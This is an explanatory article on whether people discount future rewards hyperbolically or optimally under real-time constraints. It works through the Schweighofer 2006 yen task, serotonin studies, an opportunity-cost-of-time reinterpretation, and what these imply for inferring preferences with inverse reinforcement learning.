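# Do people discount the future hyperbolically or optimally when time is limited, and what does the answer mean for learning preferences from behaviour?

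## What does it mean to say that people discount the future hyperbolically?

Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Psychologists and economists study it mostly by asking people to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, such as 100 dollars today or 110 dollars tomorrow. The 100 dollars is the smaller-sooner option, with reward R_S and delay D_S, and the 110 dollars is the larger-later option, with reward R_L and delay D_L. A discount function describes how a reward's value falls with its delay, and its shape affects whether a person can keep to a plan.

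When people answer questions about money at future dates, a hyperbola usually fits their choices better than the exponential curve of standard economic theory. *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues, 2006) reported the opposite for a task in which volunteers sat through every delay and had a fixed total time to earn. Whether the two findings conflict depends partly on what "discounting" covers. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later reward, including doubt that it will arrive. It keeps "time preference" for the plain wish to have something good sooner, which a curve fitted to choices does not separate from the other reasons.

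### The three formulas

Write V for the value today of a reward R that arrives after a delay D. Under exponential discounting,

V = R·exp(−kD)

where k is the decay rate. Each further day of delay takes away the same fraction of whatever value is left. With k = 0.05 per day that fraction is about 5%, and it is the same for tomorrow as for a day next year.

Under hyperbolic discounting,

V = R/(1 + hD)

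where h is the steepness. Value falls fast at first and slowly later. The proportional rate of loss at delay D works out as h/(1 + hD), so with h = 0.2 per day it starts at 20% a day and has dropped below 3% a day after a month. (Many papers write k for both constants, among them Kalenscher and Pennartz (2008), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the future?*, so a bare "k" in this literature needs checking.)

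The quasi-hyperbolic model has two parts:

V = R if D = 0, and V = β·δ^D·R if D > 0

Here δ is the exponential discount factor, the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each period of delay, and D is the number of periods. The extra factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything that is not available immediately, which is the simplest form of present bias. When β = 1, discounting is exponential.

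Economists often use "hyperbolic" loosely. Frederick and colleagues apply the word to any discount function whose rate declines with delay, including the quasi-hyperbolic model. So a finding of "hyperbolic discounting" may mean that R/(1 + hD) fitted the data well, or only that people were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future.

### A preference that reverses

A person might prefer 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. In both choices, the larger amount is ten dollars more and comes one day later. The values below are in dollars and use illustrative daily discount rates.

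| Discount function | $100 now | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | 100 | 104.64 | 22.31 | 23.35 |
| Exponential, k = 0.15 | 100 | 94.68 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Hyperbolic, h = 0.2 | 100 | 91.67 | 14.29 | 15.28 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 0.999 | 100 | 98.90 | 87.34 | 95.98 |

An exponential discounter either waits in both cases or waits in neither, so no value of k produces the mixed pattern. The ratio of the later reward's value to the sooner one's is 1.1·exp(−k), because the 30 days cancel out. If k is below about 0.095, this ratio is above one and the discounter waits, however far away the two rewards are.

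For the hyperbola the same ratio is 1.1·(1 + hD)/(1 + h(D + 1)), and D does not cancel. With h = 0.2, both options are worth exactly 50 dollars when the smaller one is five days off. The person plans to wait for the larger one when the smaller one is further away than that, but wants the 100 dollars once it is nearer. Switching from the larger, later option to the smaller, sooner one merely because both have drawn nearer is called a preference reversal. The quasi-hyperbolic person switches too, but only when the 100 dollars becomes available at once.

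The hyperbolic row requires more impatience than most people have. To take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, a person with a plain hyperbola needs h above 0.1, which means valuing 100 dollars in a month at less than 25 dollars now. Frederick and colleagues cite a survey by Richard Thaler in which the median respondent wanted 20 dollars in a month in place of 15 now. That implies an h of about 0.011 per day, and a person with that h would wait a day for the extra ten dollars. The quasi-hyperbolic model produces the reversal without such extreme impatience, because β reduces the value of all delayed rewards by the same proportion, however long the delay.

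Someone who discounts exponentially and turns down the 110 dollars must value a million dollars a year from now at far less than a cent. This is odd but consistent, and consistency is all that economists usually mean when they call exponential discounting rational.

Most of the evidence for reversals comes from asking people about both pairs on the same day. Frederick and colleagues point out that this shows a reversal between two questions, while the claim of interest is that a person's choice reverses between two dates. To infer that from same-day answers, a researcher has to assume that the person will discount the future next month in the same way as they do today.

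### Where the formulas came from

Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting to economics as a convenience in 1937, in a five-page article mainly about how to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income or goods. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, quotes him assuming a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and admitting that it was "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of satisfactions. Samuelson also noticed that a person with a constant rate will make the same decision at each moment as he would have made at the start.

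Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if discounting depends on how far off a date is, only a constant discount rate ensures that people will keep to their earlier plans. Suppose in 1956 a man decides how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, both years are one year closer, and he will confirm his plan only if their relative weight has not changed. For that to hold for every pair of dates, the weight must fall by the same proportion with each year of distance. Strotz set aside wants tied to a particular date. A person may want to drink champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason does not grow stronger as the day approaches.

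Strotz drew a curve that overweights the near future but gave no alternative formula. He guessed that most people are born with something like this curve and learn from their upbringing to plan as if their discount rate were constant. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, used that bowed curve to explain impulsiveness. He proposed the function 1/D, which makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. The version with a 1 added to the denominator, which Frederick and colleagues credit to Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987, removes this problem.

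Mazur also supplied a way to tell the curves apart. The experimenter fixes both rewards and one delay, then adjusts the other delay until the subject picks each option equally often, and repeats this for several values of the fixed delay. Plotting D_L against D_S gives an indifference line. For an exponential discounter it is

D_L = D_S + ln(R_L/R_S)/k

which has a slope of 1 whatever the rewards. For a hyperbolic discounter it is

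D_L = (R_L/R_S)·D_S + (R_L/R_S − 1)/h

and the slope is the ratio of the rewards. If the larger reward is twice the smaller, each extra second before the small one makes the subject willing to wait two extra seconds for the large one. The simulations in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* apply the same test to artificial agents.

The quasi-hyperbolic formula originated separately, in 1968, when Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it to describe how much one generation cares about the next. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to a single person's saving, named it, and used it to explain why people might want to hold assets that are hard to sell. Laibson chose it because it behaves roughly like a hyperbola and is nearly as easy to work with as an exponential.

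This history doesn't settle whether a hyperbola describes the mental process behind people's choices. In *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014) distinguished a formula that summarises choices from a process that produces them. They reviewed research on health and concluded that cues in the surroundings and changes in motivational state, neither of which appears in R/(1 + hD), often trigger the lapses that people attribute to hyperbolic discounting.

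### From values to choices

A discount function yields values, and people do not choose the higher value every time. The usual bridge is the softmax rule, under which the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(θV). With two options this becomes

P(larger-later) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(V_L − V_S)))

where V_L and V_S are the discounted values of the two options. The constant θ, the inverse temperature, controls how random the choices are. (Schweighofer and colleagues write it β, which has nothing to do with the β of present bias.) At θ = 0 the person tosses a coin. As θ grows, the person takes the more valuable option more and more reliably. When the values are equal the probability is one half, so the indifference line stays where it was.

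To fit the model, a researcher chooses a discount function and values for θ and for h or k, computes the probability of each choice the person made, and multiplies these probabilities together. The best-fitting parameters are those that make the product largest. Most studies decide between an exponential and a hyperbola by comparing their fits in this way. Researchers can infer preferences by the same method, treating the rewards as unknown and finding those that would have made the observed choices most likely.

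Randomness in people's choices makes reversals harder to spot than the table suggests. If θ is 0.1 per dollar, the hyperbolic person in the table takes the larger-later option about 30% of the time when the pair is near and about 52% of the time when it is a month away. The impatient exponential person, whose preference never reverses, goes from 37% to just under 50%, because after a month's discounting both options are worth about a dollar and the choice is nearly a coin toss. A rise in patience with distance is therefore weak evidence of hyperbolic discounting. To show a reversal, the share of larger-later choices has to cross one half, and a few dozen choices per person are too few to distinguish 50% from 52%.

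### Three things "limited time" can mean

In a questionnaire about future dates, time is only part of each option's description. *I want to media multitask and I want to do it now* used a typical version, which paired 100 Canadian dollars after a delay with each of 25 smaller immediate amounts, for seven delays from one day to five years. All 175 choices were hypothetical, and nobody waited for anything. Even if the money had been real, someone who chose the 100 dollars in a year could still have worked, spent money or answered the next question in the meantime.

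Under a real-time constraint, people live through each delay, the total time is fixed, and waiting for one reward leaves less time to earn others. Suppose someone has ten minutes to collect coins and can take one coin after three seconds or two coins after ten, with a two-second pause after each reward. Taking one coin every time makes a cycle of five seconds and earns 120 coins. Waiting for two every time makes a cycle of twelve seconds and earns 100. A person who has no impatience and just wants coins should therefore take the smaller, sooner reward.

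This happens only when both features are present. If the experimenter lengthens the pause after the quick reward so that every cycle lasts twelve seconds, people still experience the delays, but waiting no longer loses them coins and instead earns twice as much as taking the quick reward.

A deadline for making a decision is a different kind of time limit. Someone who has two seconds to choose between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow faces the same rewards and delays as someone who has an hour. Time pressure might make choices more random (a lower θ) or more impulsive (a higher h), but it does not change what a person gives up by waiting. The dispute over whether people choose hyperbolically or optimally is about questionnaires and fixed-time tasks, so results on rushed decisions do not bear on it directly.

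### Inferring wants from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a person's reward function, the numbers that represent how much they value each state or action, from their behaviour. An IRL system needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a reward function produces choices. Softmax is often part of that rule, and a discount function is another part. If someone in the coin task takes the single coin every time, a system whose model leaves out time will infer that they value one coin more than two. If the model includes a steep hyperbola, the same choices fit a person who prefers two coins but is too impatient to wait seven more seconds. If the model includes the ten-minute limit, they fit a person who wants as many coins as possible and is choosing correctly to get them. A system meant to help that person would act differently in each case,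 but it can't tell from the choices alone which case it is in.

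## What happened when people had a fixed time in which to earn?

Schweighofer and colleagues gave volunteers a longer version of the coin problem. The volunteers had seventeen and a half minutes to collect small rewards that came quickly or large ones that came slowly. Unlike in the coin problem, the delays changed on every trial, so always choosing the same option was not the best plan. The researchers expected hyperbolic discounting to cost people money. When both delays are long, a hyperbolic discounter tends to wait for the large reward, but taking the small one and hoping for shorter delays on the next trial may earn more.

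### One trial, step by step

The volunteer sees two squares side by side, each a mosaic of 100 patches, some of them black. The white square pays 5 yen (about five US cents) and the yellow one pays 20. The more black patches a square has, the longer the wait. After about half a second, a cross on the screen turns red and the volunteer presses the left or right button to pick a square. The next step begins 1.5 seconds after the last one began, with about ten of the chosen square's black patches now filled with colour and the other square unchanged. The volunteer keeps choosing until one square has no black left. The reward then appears for 1.5 seconds, the inter-trial interval, and two new mosaics follow. The squares swap sides at random between steps to keep people's attention on the screen.

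White squares started with 5 to 25 black patches and yellow squares with 25 to 95. A white square usually took one to three steps (1.5 to 4.5 seconds), and a yellow one took three to ten steps (4.5 to 15 seconds). The researchers used patches instead of numbers so that participants could not divide yen by seconds.

Each person had five 210-second sessions, 700 steps in total, with short rests between them. Everyone had already done at least one practice session. At the end, they received whatever they had earned.

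### Where the indifference line fell

The large reward is four times the small one, so the indifference line has a slope of 4 for a hyperbolic discounter and a slope of 1 for an exponential one. The two curves lead to similar choices when the white square is quick and to very different choices when it is slow.

The exponential and hyperbolic curves that best fitted the volunteers imply similar choices when the white delay is short but different ones when it is long. With an exponential decay rate of 0.26 per second, a person will wait up to 5.3 seconds longer for yellow than for white, whatever the white delay is. The limit for yellow is therefore 6.8 seconds when white takes 1.5 seconds, and 9.8 seconds when white takes 4.5. With a hyperbola of steepness h = 2.6 per second, those limits are about 7.2 and 19 seconds. No yellow square took 19 seconds, so a person with the hyperbolic curve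 would always choose yellow when white took 4.5 seconds.

Without assuming either curve, the researchers used logistic regression to find the straight line that best separated each volunteer's yellow choices from their white ones. The average slope was 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between people.

They then fitted the discount functions directly. The error in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a person's actual choices, averaged over the 20 volunteers, so a lower error means a better fit.

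| Model | Free parameters | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (logistic regression) | 2 | 94.6 |
| Generalised hyperbola | 3 | 101 |
| Exponential | 2 | 107 |
| Hyperbola, R/(T + D) | 2 | 155 |
| Hyperbola, R/(1 + hD) | 2 | 161 |

The exponential fit much better than either hyperbola (p < 0.005 for each). The two hyperbolas are the same model, since R/(T + D) is R/(1 + hD) with h = 1/T and a change of scale that the inverse temperature θ absorbs. The difference of six between their results must therefore come from the fitting routine, and it gives some idea of how precise these numbers are.

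### Were all the volunteers exponential?

An average slope near 1 could conceal a mixture of people. The generalised hyperbola addresses this with one extra parameter:

V = R/(1 + λD)^(v/λ)

When λ equals v, this is the ordinary hyperbola, and as λ approaches zero it becomes the exponential R·exp(−vD). The slope of the indifference line in this task is 4^(λ/v), so a person's slope can be any value from 1 upwards. Fourteen of the 20 people had slopes between 1 and 1.0001. Four had slopes of 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4, and the other two had slopes of 3.2 and 3.5, close to the hyperbolic value of 4.

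Schweighofer and colleagues call the fourteen pure exponential discounters and the next four near-exponential. Both labels are a little generous. A slope of 2.4 is about halfway between the two models. For the fourteen, it is safer to say only that they showed no sign of a hyperbola, because the fitting procedure did not let λ go below zero. A volunteer whose actual slope was 0.7 would also have come out at exactly 1. There were probably some such volunteers, because the logistic regression, which did not have this limit, gave a lower average slope (1.1 against 1.42).

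The extra parameter did not significantly improve the average fit (p = 0.46), but that average includes fourteen people whose curves reduced to exponentials, for whom the parameter could not have helped. The whole improvement therefore came from the other six, at roughly 20 points each, which suggests that their departures from the exponential were real.

A further check did not assume any particular formula for the discount curve. It used the fact that a hyperbola is a weighted sum of many exponentials. If each curve exp(−kD), with decay rate k, gets weight (1/h)·exp(−k/h), the weighted curves add up to exactly 1/(1 + hD). The researchers therefore built each person's discount function from exponentials with decay rates between 0 and 1 per second, in steps of 0.05, and fitted the weights to that person's choices. The resulting curve would be roughly hyperbolic if the weight was spread over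 many rates and exponential if it was all on one.

Everyone had one narrow peak, at a decay rate between 0.13 and 0.35 per second, with an average of 0.25. Thirteen people had only this peak, and fits of the generalised hyperbola had also classed all thirteen as exponential. The other seven had a second, faster component, near 0.75 per second for two people and at 1 for five. Since 1 was the fastest rate allowed, the true rate for those five could be higher. Schweighofer and colleagues interpreted a component this fast as an extra preference for a white square that needed only one more step, which is close to the quasi-hyperbolic model.

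### How close were they to the best possible?

The word "optimal" in the paper's title is based on a separate calculation, which assumes no discount function. Suppose a person takes yellow whenever the delays fall on or below some line D_L = a·D_S + b, and never makes a mistake. For each a and b, one can calculate the expected reward per trial divided by the expected time per trial. The researchers set the derivatives of this ratio to zero and found one solution, with a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 6.93 seconds.

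They also varied the rewards, the range of delays and the inter-trial interval to see whether the slope depended on their settings. The best intercept changed but the best slope stayed at 1, because an extra second of waiting takes up the same amount of earning time whichever reward follows it.

The paper gives a best decay rate of 0.25 per second, against the volunteers' 0.26, but the match was not that close. An intercept of 6.93 seconds corresponds to a decay rate of ln 4/6.93, or 0.20. The 0.25 figure seems to come from subtracting the 1.5-second pause from the intercept, but the pause follows both rewards and so cancels out of the comparison. Measured against a rate of 0.20, the volunteers were somewhat too impatient. They would wait up to about 5.3 extra seconds for yellow, when waiting up to 6.9 would have earned more.

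The volunteers earned 1,840 yen on average, with a standard deviation of 71 yen. From the task's timings, we can roughly estimate what other ways of choosing would have earned in the same 1,050 seconds if we round each delay up to a whole step and ignore trials cut short by the end of a session.

| Way of choosing | Approximate earnings (yen) |
|---|---|
| White every time | 1,170 |
| A coin toss on each trial | 1,670 |
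| Yellow every time | 1,870 |
| The volunteers' fitted exponential, without errors | 1,930 |
| The volunteers' fitted hyperbola, without errors | 1,970 |
| The computed best line, without errors | 2,020 |

Someone who pressed yellow every time, ignoring the delays, would have earned about as much as the average volunteer. So the earnings aren't evidence of skill, and the case for near-optimal behaviour has to rest on the pattern of choices. The choices did follow the delays, with roughly the right slope.

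The table also makes it unlikely that people learned the slope from their winnings. A consistent hyperbolic discounter would have given up only about 50 yen (50 US cents) over the whole experiment, and chance variation in the delays could easily hide a difference that small. It seems more likely that the volunteers arrived with a rule of thumb that happens to produce a slope near 1.

### How far the result reaches

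At a decay rate of 0.26 per second, a reward loses half its value every 2.7 seconds, so 20 yen a minute away is worth a few millionths of a yen now. People don't discount this steeply in everyday life, and the rate is several orders of magnitude steeper than those from questionnaires. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that people choose a rate to suit the task. They knew of no earlier demonstration of exponential discounting in people, and they argue that their result counts against hyperbolic discounting as a universal principle. One clear exception is enough to count against a universal principle, and the difference in fit is large enough to provide one.

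The experiment is much weaker as a guide to how people behave in general. It tested only 20 men, in one laboratory, and other researchers need to repeat it. All the volunteers were men because changes in oestrogen over the menstrual cycle affect serotonin, the chemical messenger in the brain that the project was mainly about. They drank an amino acid mixture six hours before the task. The choices reported here come from the day when the mixture was meant to leave serotonin at its normal level, although it left their blood with somewhat more tryptophan, the raw material for serotonin, than usual. The researchers had excluded two other men, one because his blood showed no response to the high-tryptophan drink and one because a fault lost some of his data.

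The design also tests the slope less thoroughly than it could. White squares took only one, two or three steps, so each person's line rests on a narrow range of D_S, and there was only one pair of rewards. The most direct test would be to change the ratio of the rewards and see whether the slope changes. The researchers predicted that it would not, but said this needed testing because people may not value rewards in proportion to their size.

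The way people were paid also raises a doubt, because the yen on the screen were a running total and choosing white did not get anyone paid sooner. In 1992, Forzano and Logue had found that people choose more impulsively when they get juice after each choice than when they collect money or points to exchange at the end.

### The same task with juice

Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues (2007) also ran a version of the task with a drink as the reward, in *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*. Twelve young men did the task in a brain scanner after a day on no more than half a litre of water. A completed white square delivered 0.8 ml of a sports drink through a tube, and a yellow one delivered 3.2 ml. Each step lasted 2.5 seconds, and a yellow square could take about 30 seconds to complete. There were eight sessions of three minutes each, so waiting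 longer for one drink still left less time to earn others.

Saori Tanaka's doctoral dissertation, *Functional Model of Serotonin in Human Reward System* (2006), describes the same experiment and reports the slopes. The average was 2.7 on the normal-serotonin day and 2.5 and 2.8 on the other two days, about midway between the exponential's 1 and the hyperbola's 4. The ratio of the rewards was the same as in the money task, so a real reward at the end of each wait may well have made people discount more hyperbolically.

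The comparison is imperfect, though. The delays were longer, the men were thirsty, and the slopes varied widely from person to person (the standard deviation on the normal day was 2.2). The speed at which the squares filled also changed between sessions. Someone trying to get as much juice as possible would have shifted their line each time, so a single line fitted to all the sessions need not have a slope of 1. Still, the same laboratory got a different slope from a very similar task, which matters for anyone citing the 2006 result as the way people discount under a real-time constraint.

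### Does serotonin change the steepness?

If people adjust their discount rate to suit the task, something in the brain must adjust it, and the group's candidate was serotonin. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, so a drink with no tryptophan lowers serotonin for some hours, and a drink high in tryptophan is meant to raise it. Every volunteer took part three times, once with each drink and once with the control mixture.

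In the juice experiment the drinks made no difference to what people chose, but the brain scans differed. The share of large rewards was practically the same on all three days, and so were the slopes. Tanaka and colleagues calculated how much the coming reward should be worth at each moment under six discount rates, then looked for activity that rose and fell with each set of values in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Activity in the lower part of the striatum followed the steeply discounted values when serotonin was low, and activity in the upper part followed the gently discounted ones when it was high. They got much the same map using a hyperbola, so the scans do not help to decide between the two curves. The map is suggestive at best, because the study had twelve people and its statistical thresholds were not corrected for the number of places searched.

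The next study, *Low-Serotonin Levels Increase Delayed Reward Discounting in Humans* (Schweighofer, Bertin and colleagues, 2008), used a "dynamic" version of the task, in which volunteers had to keep updating their estimates of what the rewards were worth. When their serotonin was low, they took the small reward more often, and their fitted discount rate was steeper than on normal- and high-serotonin days. They learned just as fast and chose no more randomly, so differences in learning speed or randomness don't explain the extra impatience.

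This result complicates the idea that people fit their discounting to the task. The drink did not change the task, so the discount rate that would have earned the most was the same on all three days, but the volunteers' own rate changed. How steeply a person discounts in a task like this must depend on the state of their brain as well as on the task.

Serotonin may not have the same effect on longer waits. Deza-Araujo, Rietschel and colleagues (2019), in *No evidence for the involvement of serotonin or the 5-HTTLPR genotype*, gave tryptophan drinks to 90 people and found no effect on choices involving delays of days, weeks or months. In a larger group of 611, a gene variant that affects how the brain handles serotonin made no difference either. The researchers speculate that serotonin matters more when delays last seconds and people actually sit through them.

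The best current summary is a 2025 meta-analysis by Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*. Across placebo-controlled experiments on healthy volunteers, raising serotonin was associated with less discounting of delayed rewards, by about a third of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval (0.02 to 0.67) barely excludes zero, and the estimate is based on at most nine studies.

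## Did those people discount exponentially, or did they put a price on time?

Schweighofer and colleagues took an indifference line with a slope near 1 as the mark of exponential discounting. But someone who doesn't discount at all can produce the same line if they want as many yen as possible and treat each second of waiting as costing a fixed amount they could otherwise have earned.

### The best policy

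Let ρ be the highest overall reward rate anyone can achieve in the task, meaning total reward divided by total time, pauses included. A reward R that takes D seconds, with a pause of T seconds after it, uses up D + T seconds. At the average rate those seconds would have brought in ρ(D + T), which is the opportunity cost of time. So the net gain from the choice is

R − ρ(D + T)

The pause is the same after either reward, so it cancels when the person compares the two. They should take the larger reward when R_L − ρD_L is more than R_S − ρD_S, or equivalently when

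D_L − D_S < (R_L − R_S)/ρ

Only the difference between the delays matters, so the best slope stayed at 1 when Schweighofer and colleagues varied the rewards and the pause.

This may look circular, since ρ depends on how the person chooses. But ρ is the highest achievable rate, so no policy can earn more than ρ times the time it takes. For every policy, then, the average of R − ρ(D + T) is zero or less, and the best policy is the one that reaches zero. To find it, the person needs to make that average as large as possible. The delays on the next trial don't depend on the last choice, so they can do this one trial at a time, which gives the rule above. (The end of a session is an exception, because time left over is then worth nothing.)

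In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues state this rule for choices between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, and trace the formula R − ρD to McNamara's 1982 work on foraging. They also list the 2006 experiment among the papers that regard exponential discounting as rational, but do not work through its numbers.

### Two reasons for the same line

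With rewards of 5 and 20 yen, an exponential discounter waits for yellow when D_L − D_S is below (ln 4)/k, and someone who prices time at ρ yen per second waits when D_L − D_S is below 15/ρ. For any price, there is a decay rate that puts the line in the same place. For example, a price of 2.16 yen per second matches a k of 0.20 per second. So however many trials a volunteer did with those two rewards, we couldn't work out from the line alone which rule they were using.

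The two rules suit different situations. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) derives each separately. If a promised reward has a constant chance per second of disappearing, its expected value falls exponentially with delay. If waiting keeps someone from earning, the reward's value falls in a straight line, by ρ per second. The paper gives the example of a lawyer paid by the hour, who might sensibly buy a quick sandwich on a weekday and queue for a better lunch at the weekend. The lawyer can have the same patience and taste in lunch on both days, but waiting loses more earnings on the weekday.

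The money task resembles the lawyer's weekday. No reward disappeared while a volunteer waited for it, and everyone got their money at the end. Exponential discounting earns well there only because, with one pair of rewards and a suitable k, it makes the same choices as a rule that suits the task. This is an example of a complaint in *Rationalizing Decision-Making* that a discount function can fit the data without explaining why delayed rewards lose value, or why they lose it at that rate.

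### What price did the volunteers use?

The task's settings are enough to calculate the best price. White delays were spread evenly between 0.75 and 3.75 seconds and yellow ones between 3.75 and 14.25, with a pause of 1.5 seconds. Someone who takes yellow whenever it needs at most b extra seconds will take it on a fraction (b − 1.5)/10.5 of trials. For any b between 3 and 10.5, their overall rate in yen per second works out as

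(30 + 15b)/(37.875 + b²/2)

This is highest at b = 6.93 seconds, the intercept Schweighofer and colleagues reported. The rate at that point is 2.16 yen per second, and dividing the 15-yen difference by that rate gives 6.93 seconds again, as it should.

The match also suggests a small error in the paper's calculation. The task rounded every delay up to a whole number of 1.5-second steps, and the paper describes making the same adjustment, but the calculation gives 6.93 only without rounding. With rounding, the best threshold is about 7.8 seconds and the best rate is about 1.93 yen per second. The extra patience is worth only about ten yen over the whole experiment, and the slope is still 1, but the volunteers look less patient compared with the higher threshold.

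| Basis | Yen per second | Longest extra wait for yellow | Matching k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, delays not rounded | 2.16 | 6.9 s | 0.20 |
| Best policy, delays rounded up | 1.93 | 7.8 s | 0.18 |
| What the volunteers earned | 1.75 | 8.6 s | 0.16 |
| What their choices implied | 2.8 | 5.3 s | 0.26 |

The volunteers' 1,840 yen came to 1.75 yen per second. But they accepted at most 5.3 extra seconds for yellow, which implies a price on time of 2.8 yen per second. That price is about 45% more than the best possible player could earn per second and 60% more than the volunteers were earning.

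So if the volunteers were putting a price on time, they set it too high. Boredom doesn't explain this well, because the sessions lasted equally long whatever they chose. They may have estimated their earning rate from the good trials. The quickest yellow squares paid 20 yen in six seconds, including the pause, which is 3.3 yen per second. This is a guess, and a discount rate slightly too steep for the task would explain the same choices. Both accounts fit the slope but are somewhat off on the level.

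### Why the better rate on each trial is the wrong guide

A natural alternative is to work out the yen per second for each square and pick the square with the higher rate. Suppose white pays 5 yen in 4 seconds and yellow pays 20 yen in 14 seconds, counting the pause. White pays 1.25 yen per second and yellow pays 1.43, so yellow looks better.

But yellow's extra 15 yen take ten extra seconds, which is 1.5 yen per second. In an average ten seconds of the task, the best player earns about 19 yen, and even the volunteers earned 17.5. Someone who takes white and moves on can therefore expect 22 to 24 yen in the 14 seconds that yellow would have needed for 20. Comparing the two rates is misleading because it assumes that white's low rate continues indefinitely, when the person returns to average trials after four seconds.

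Yen per second on a single trial is R/(T + D), one of the two hyperbolas that Schweighofer and colleagues fitted, with T set to the length of the pause, so they call hyperbolic discounting in this task "greedy, but myopic". Someone who always followed the per-trial rate would take nearly every yellow square and earn roughly 1,920 yen, only a little over 100 yen less than the best player. When every trial offers the same two delays, choosing the better rate on each trial also gives the better rate overall.

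### A hint in the errors

The two accounts predict the same indifference line but different behaviour on either side of it. If choices follow the softmax rule, then for a given pair of rewards, someone who puts a price on time chooses the more valuable one equally often whenever the gap between the delays is the same, while an exponential discounter chooses it less often as both delays grow. With k at 0.26, adding three seconds to both delays, so that white goes from 1.5 to 4.5 seconds away, cuts the exponential discounter's difference in value by more than half.

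The 2006 results slightly favour a price on time. A price on time combined with softmax is a logistic regression on the two delays with the slope held at 1. The researchers did not fit that model, but their logistic regression with a free slope fitted better than the exponential and slightly better than the generalised hyperbola. Some of that advantage must come from the free slope, which could go below 1, while the slopes in the other two models could not. Refitting the original choices with the slope held at 1 would show how much of the advantage remains.

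### A test that would separate them

Changing the rewards is a more direct way to tell the accounts apart. Suppose one session mixes trials that offer 5 or 20 yen, as before, with trials that offer 15 or 30, which is ten yen more for each option. Someone who puts a price on time gets the extra ten yen either way, so they should be willing to wait equally long for the larger reward in both pairs. An exponential discounter responds to the ratio of the rewards, which drops from 4 to 2. Because ln 2 is half of ln 4, the longest wait they would accept should be half as long for the new pair.

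With the original delays and equal numbers of each pair, the thresholds would be roughly these:

| Rule | 5 or 20 yen | 15 or 30 yen |
|---|---|---|
| Price on time, ρ = 2.7 yen per second | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Exponential, k = 0.26 per second | 5.3 s | 2.7 s |

Both pairs have to be tested in the same session. If people did the 15/30 trials in a separate session, they would earn more per second, and a correct price on time would rise with their earnings. The best threshold would be about 7.8 seconds in the 5/20 session and 4.1 in the 15/30 session. Exponential discounting predicts that the second threshold is half the first, so an experimenter could mistake a correct price on time for exponential discounting.

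*The Arithmetic of Discounting* (Killeen, 2015) comes closest to this test. Killeen's theory subtracts a cost of delay from the value of a reward, whereas most models multiply the value by a discount factor. Under this theory, measured discounting must generally change with the size of the reward. Sutlief and colleagues derive a similar effect from the cost of time, in which larger rewards appear to lose value more slowly. None of these papers presents the 5/20 and 15/30 comparison, and the thresholds given here are calculations, not experimental results.

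A serious objection to the test is that it assumes people value yen in proportion to their number. Someone who values 30 yen at less than twice as much as 15 might wait less for the second pair even if they put a price on time. In the extreme case where value rises with the logarithm of the reward, subtracting a fixed amount of value per second ranks the options exactly as exponential discounting does, so no choice of amounts can distinguish the two. Such strong curvature seems unlikely for coins that add to a running total of nearly two thousand yen, but milder curvature could make the result less clear.

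Changing the pause avoids this problem. A longer pause lowers what everyone earns per second, so someone who puts a price on time should become more patient. Someone who discounts at a fixed k has no reason to change, because the pause comes after either reward. Bixter and Luhmann (2013), in *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, made this change in a version of the task that paid 5 or 20 points. With a one-second pause, their simulations put the best threshold at 7.84 seconds. The formula gives the same threshold, since a player who uses it earns about 1.91 points per second. With a six-second pause, the best policy was to wait almost every time.

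People's choices shifted in the right direction. Those with the short pause preferred the larger reward for 46% of the possible pairs of delays, and those with the long pause for 67%. This counts against the idea that people use the same discount rate in every task. It does not rule out discounting, because the two groups were different people (only 25 in all) and each group could have settled on a rate that suited its own pause. But people who discount would need something like the price of time to find a new k whenever the pause changes.

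Bixter and Luhmann interpret equal weight on the two delays as exponential discounting, but they also suggest that their participants "may not have been discounting the delayed rewards at all". Participants may instead have used a simpler method, weighing the difference in reward against the difference in delay. A rate maximiser makes the same comparison, but a person can make it without correctly judging how much reward a second is worth.

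The end of each block offers another way to distinguish the two explanations. An on-screen clock showed the time left in the block, and people could finish any trial they had started before it ran out. So once too little time remained to collect the small reward and start another trial, waiting for the large reward no longer meant giving up a later trial. Someone who values time correctly should then choose the large reward, however long the wait, while someone with a fixed discount rate should keep choosing as before.

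## When does earning as fast as possible look like hyperbolic discounting?

In the yen task, new delays came up on every trial, so one choice barely affected the person's average earning rate. When the same two options come up every time, the choice between them sets that rate. Someone who only wants to earn as fast as possible will then choose as though they discounted hyperbolically.

### The same two options every time

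Let T be the time each trial takes apart from the delay, such as the pause after a reward. Someone who always chooses a reward R with delay D gets R every T + D seconds, so the option with the higher R/(T + D) earns more over time. As in the fits to the yen task, this ranks the options the same way as the hyperbola R/(1 + hD) with h = 1/T. If T is ten seconds, someone who earns as fast as possible looks like a hyperbolic discounter with an h of 0.1 per second.

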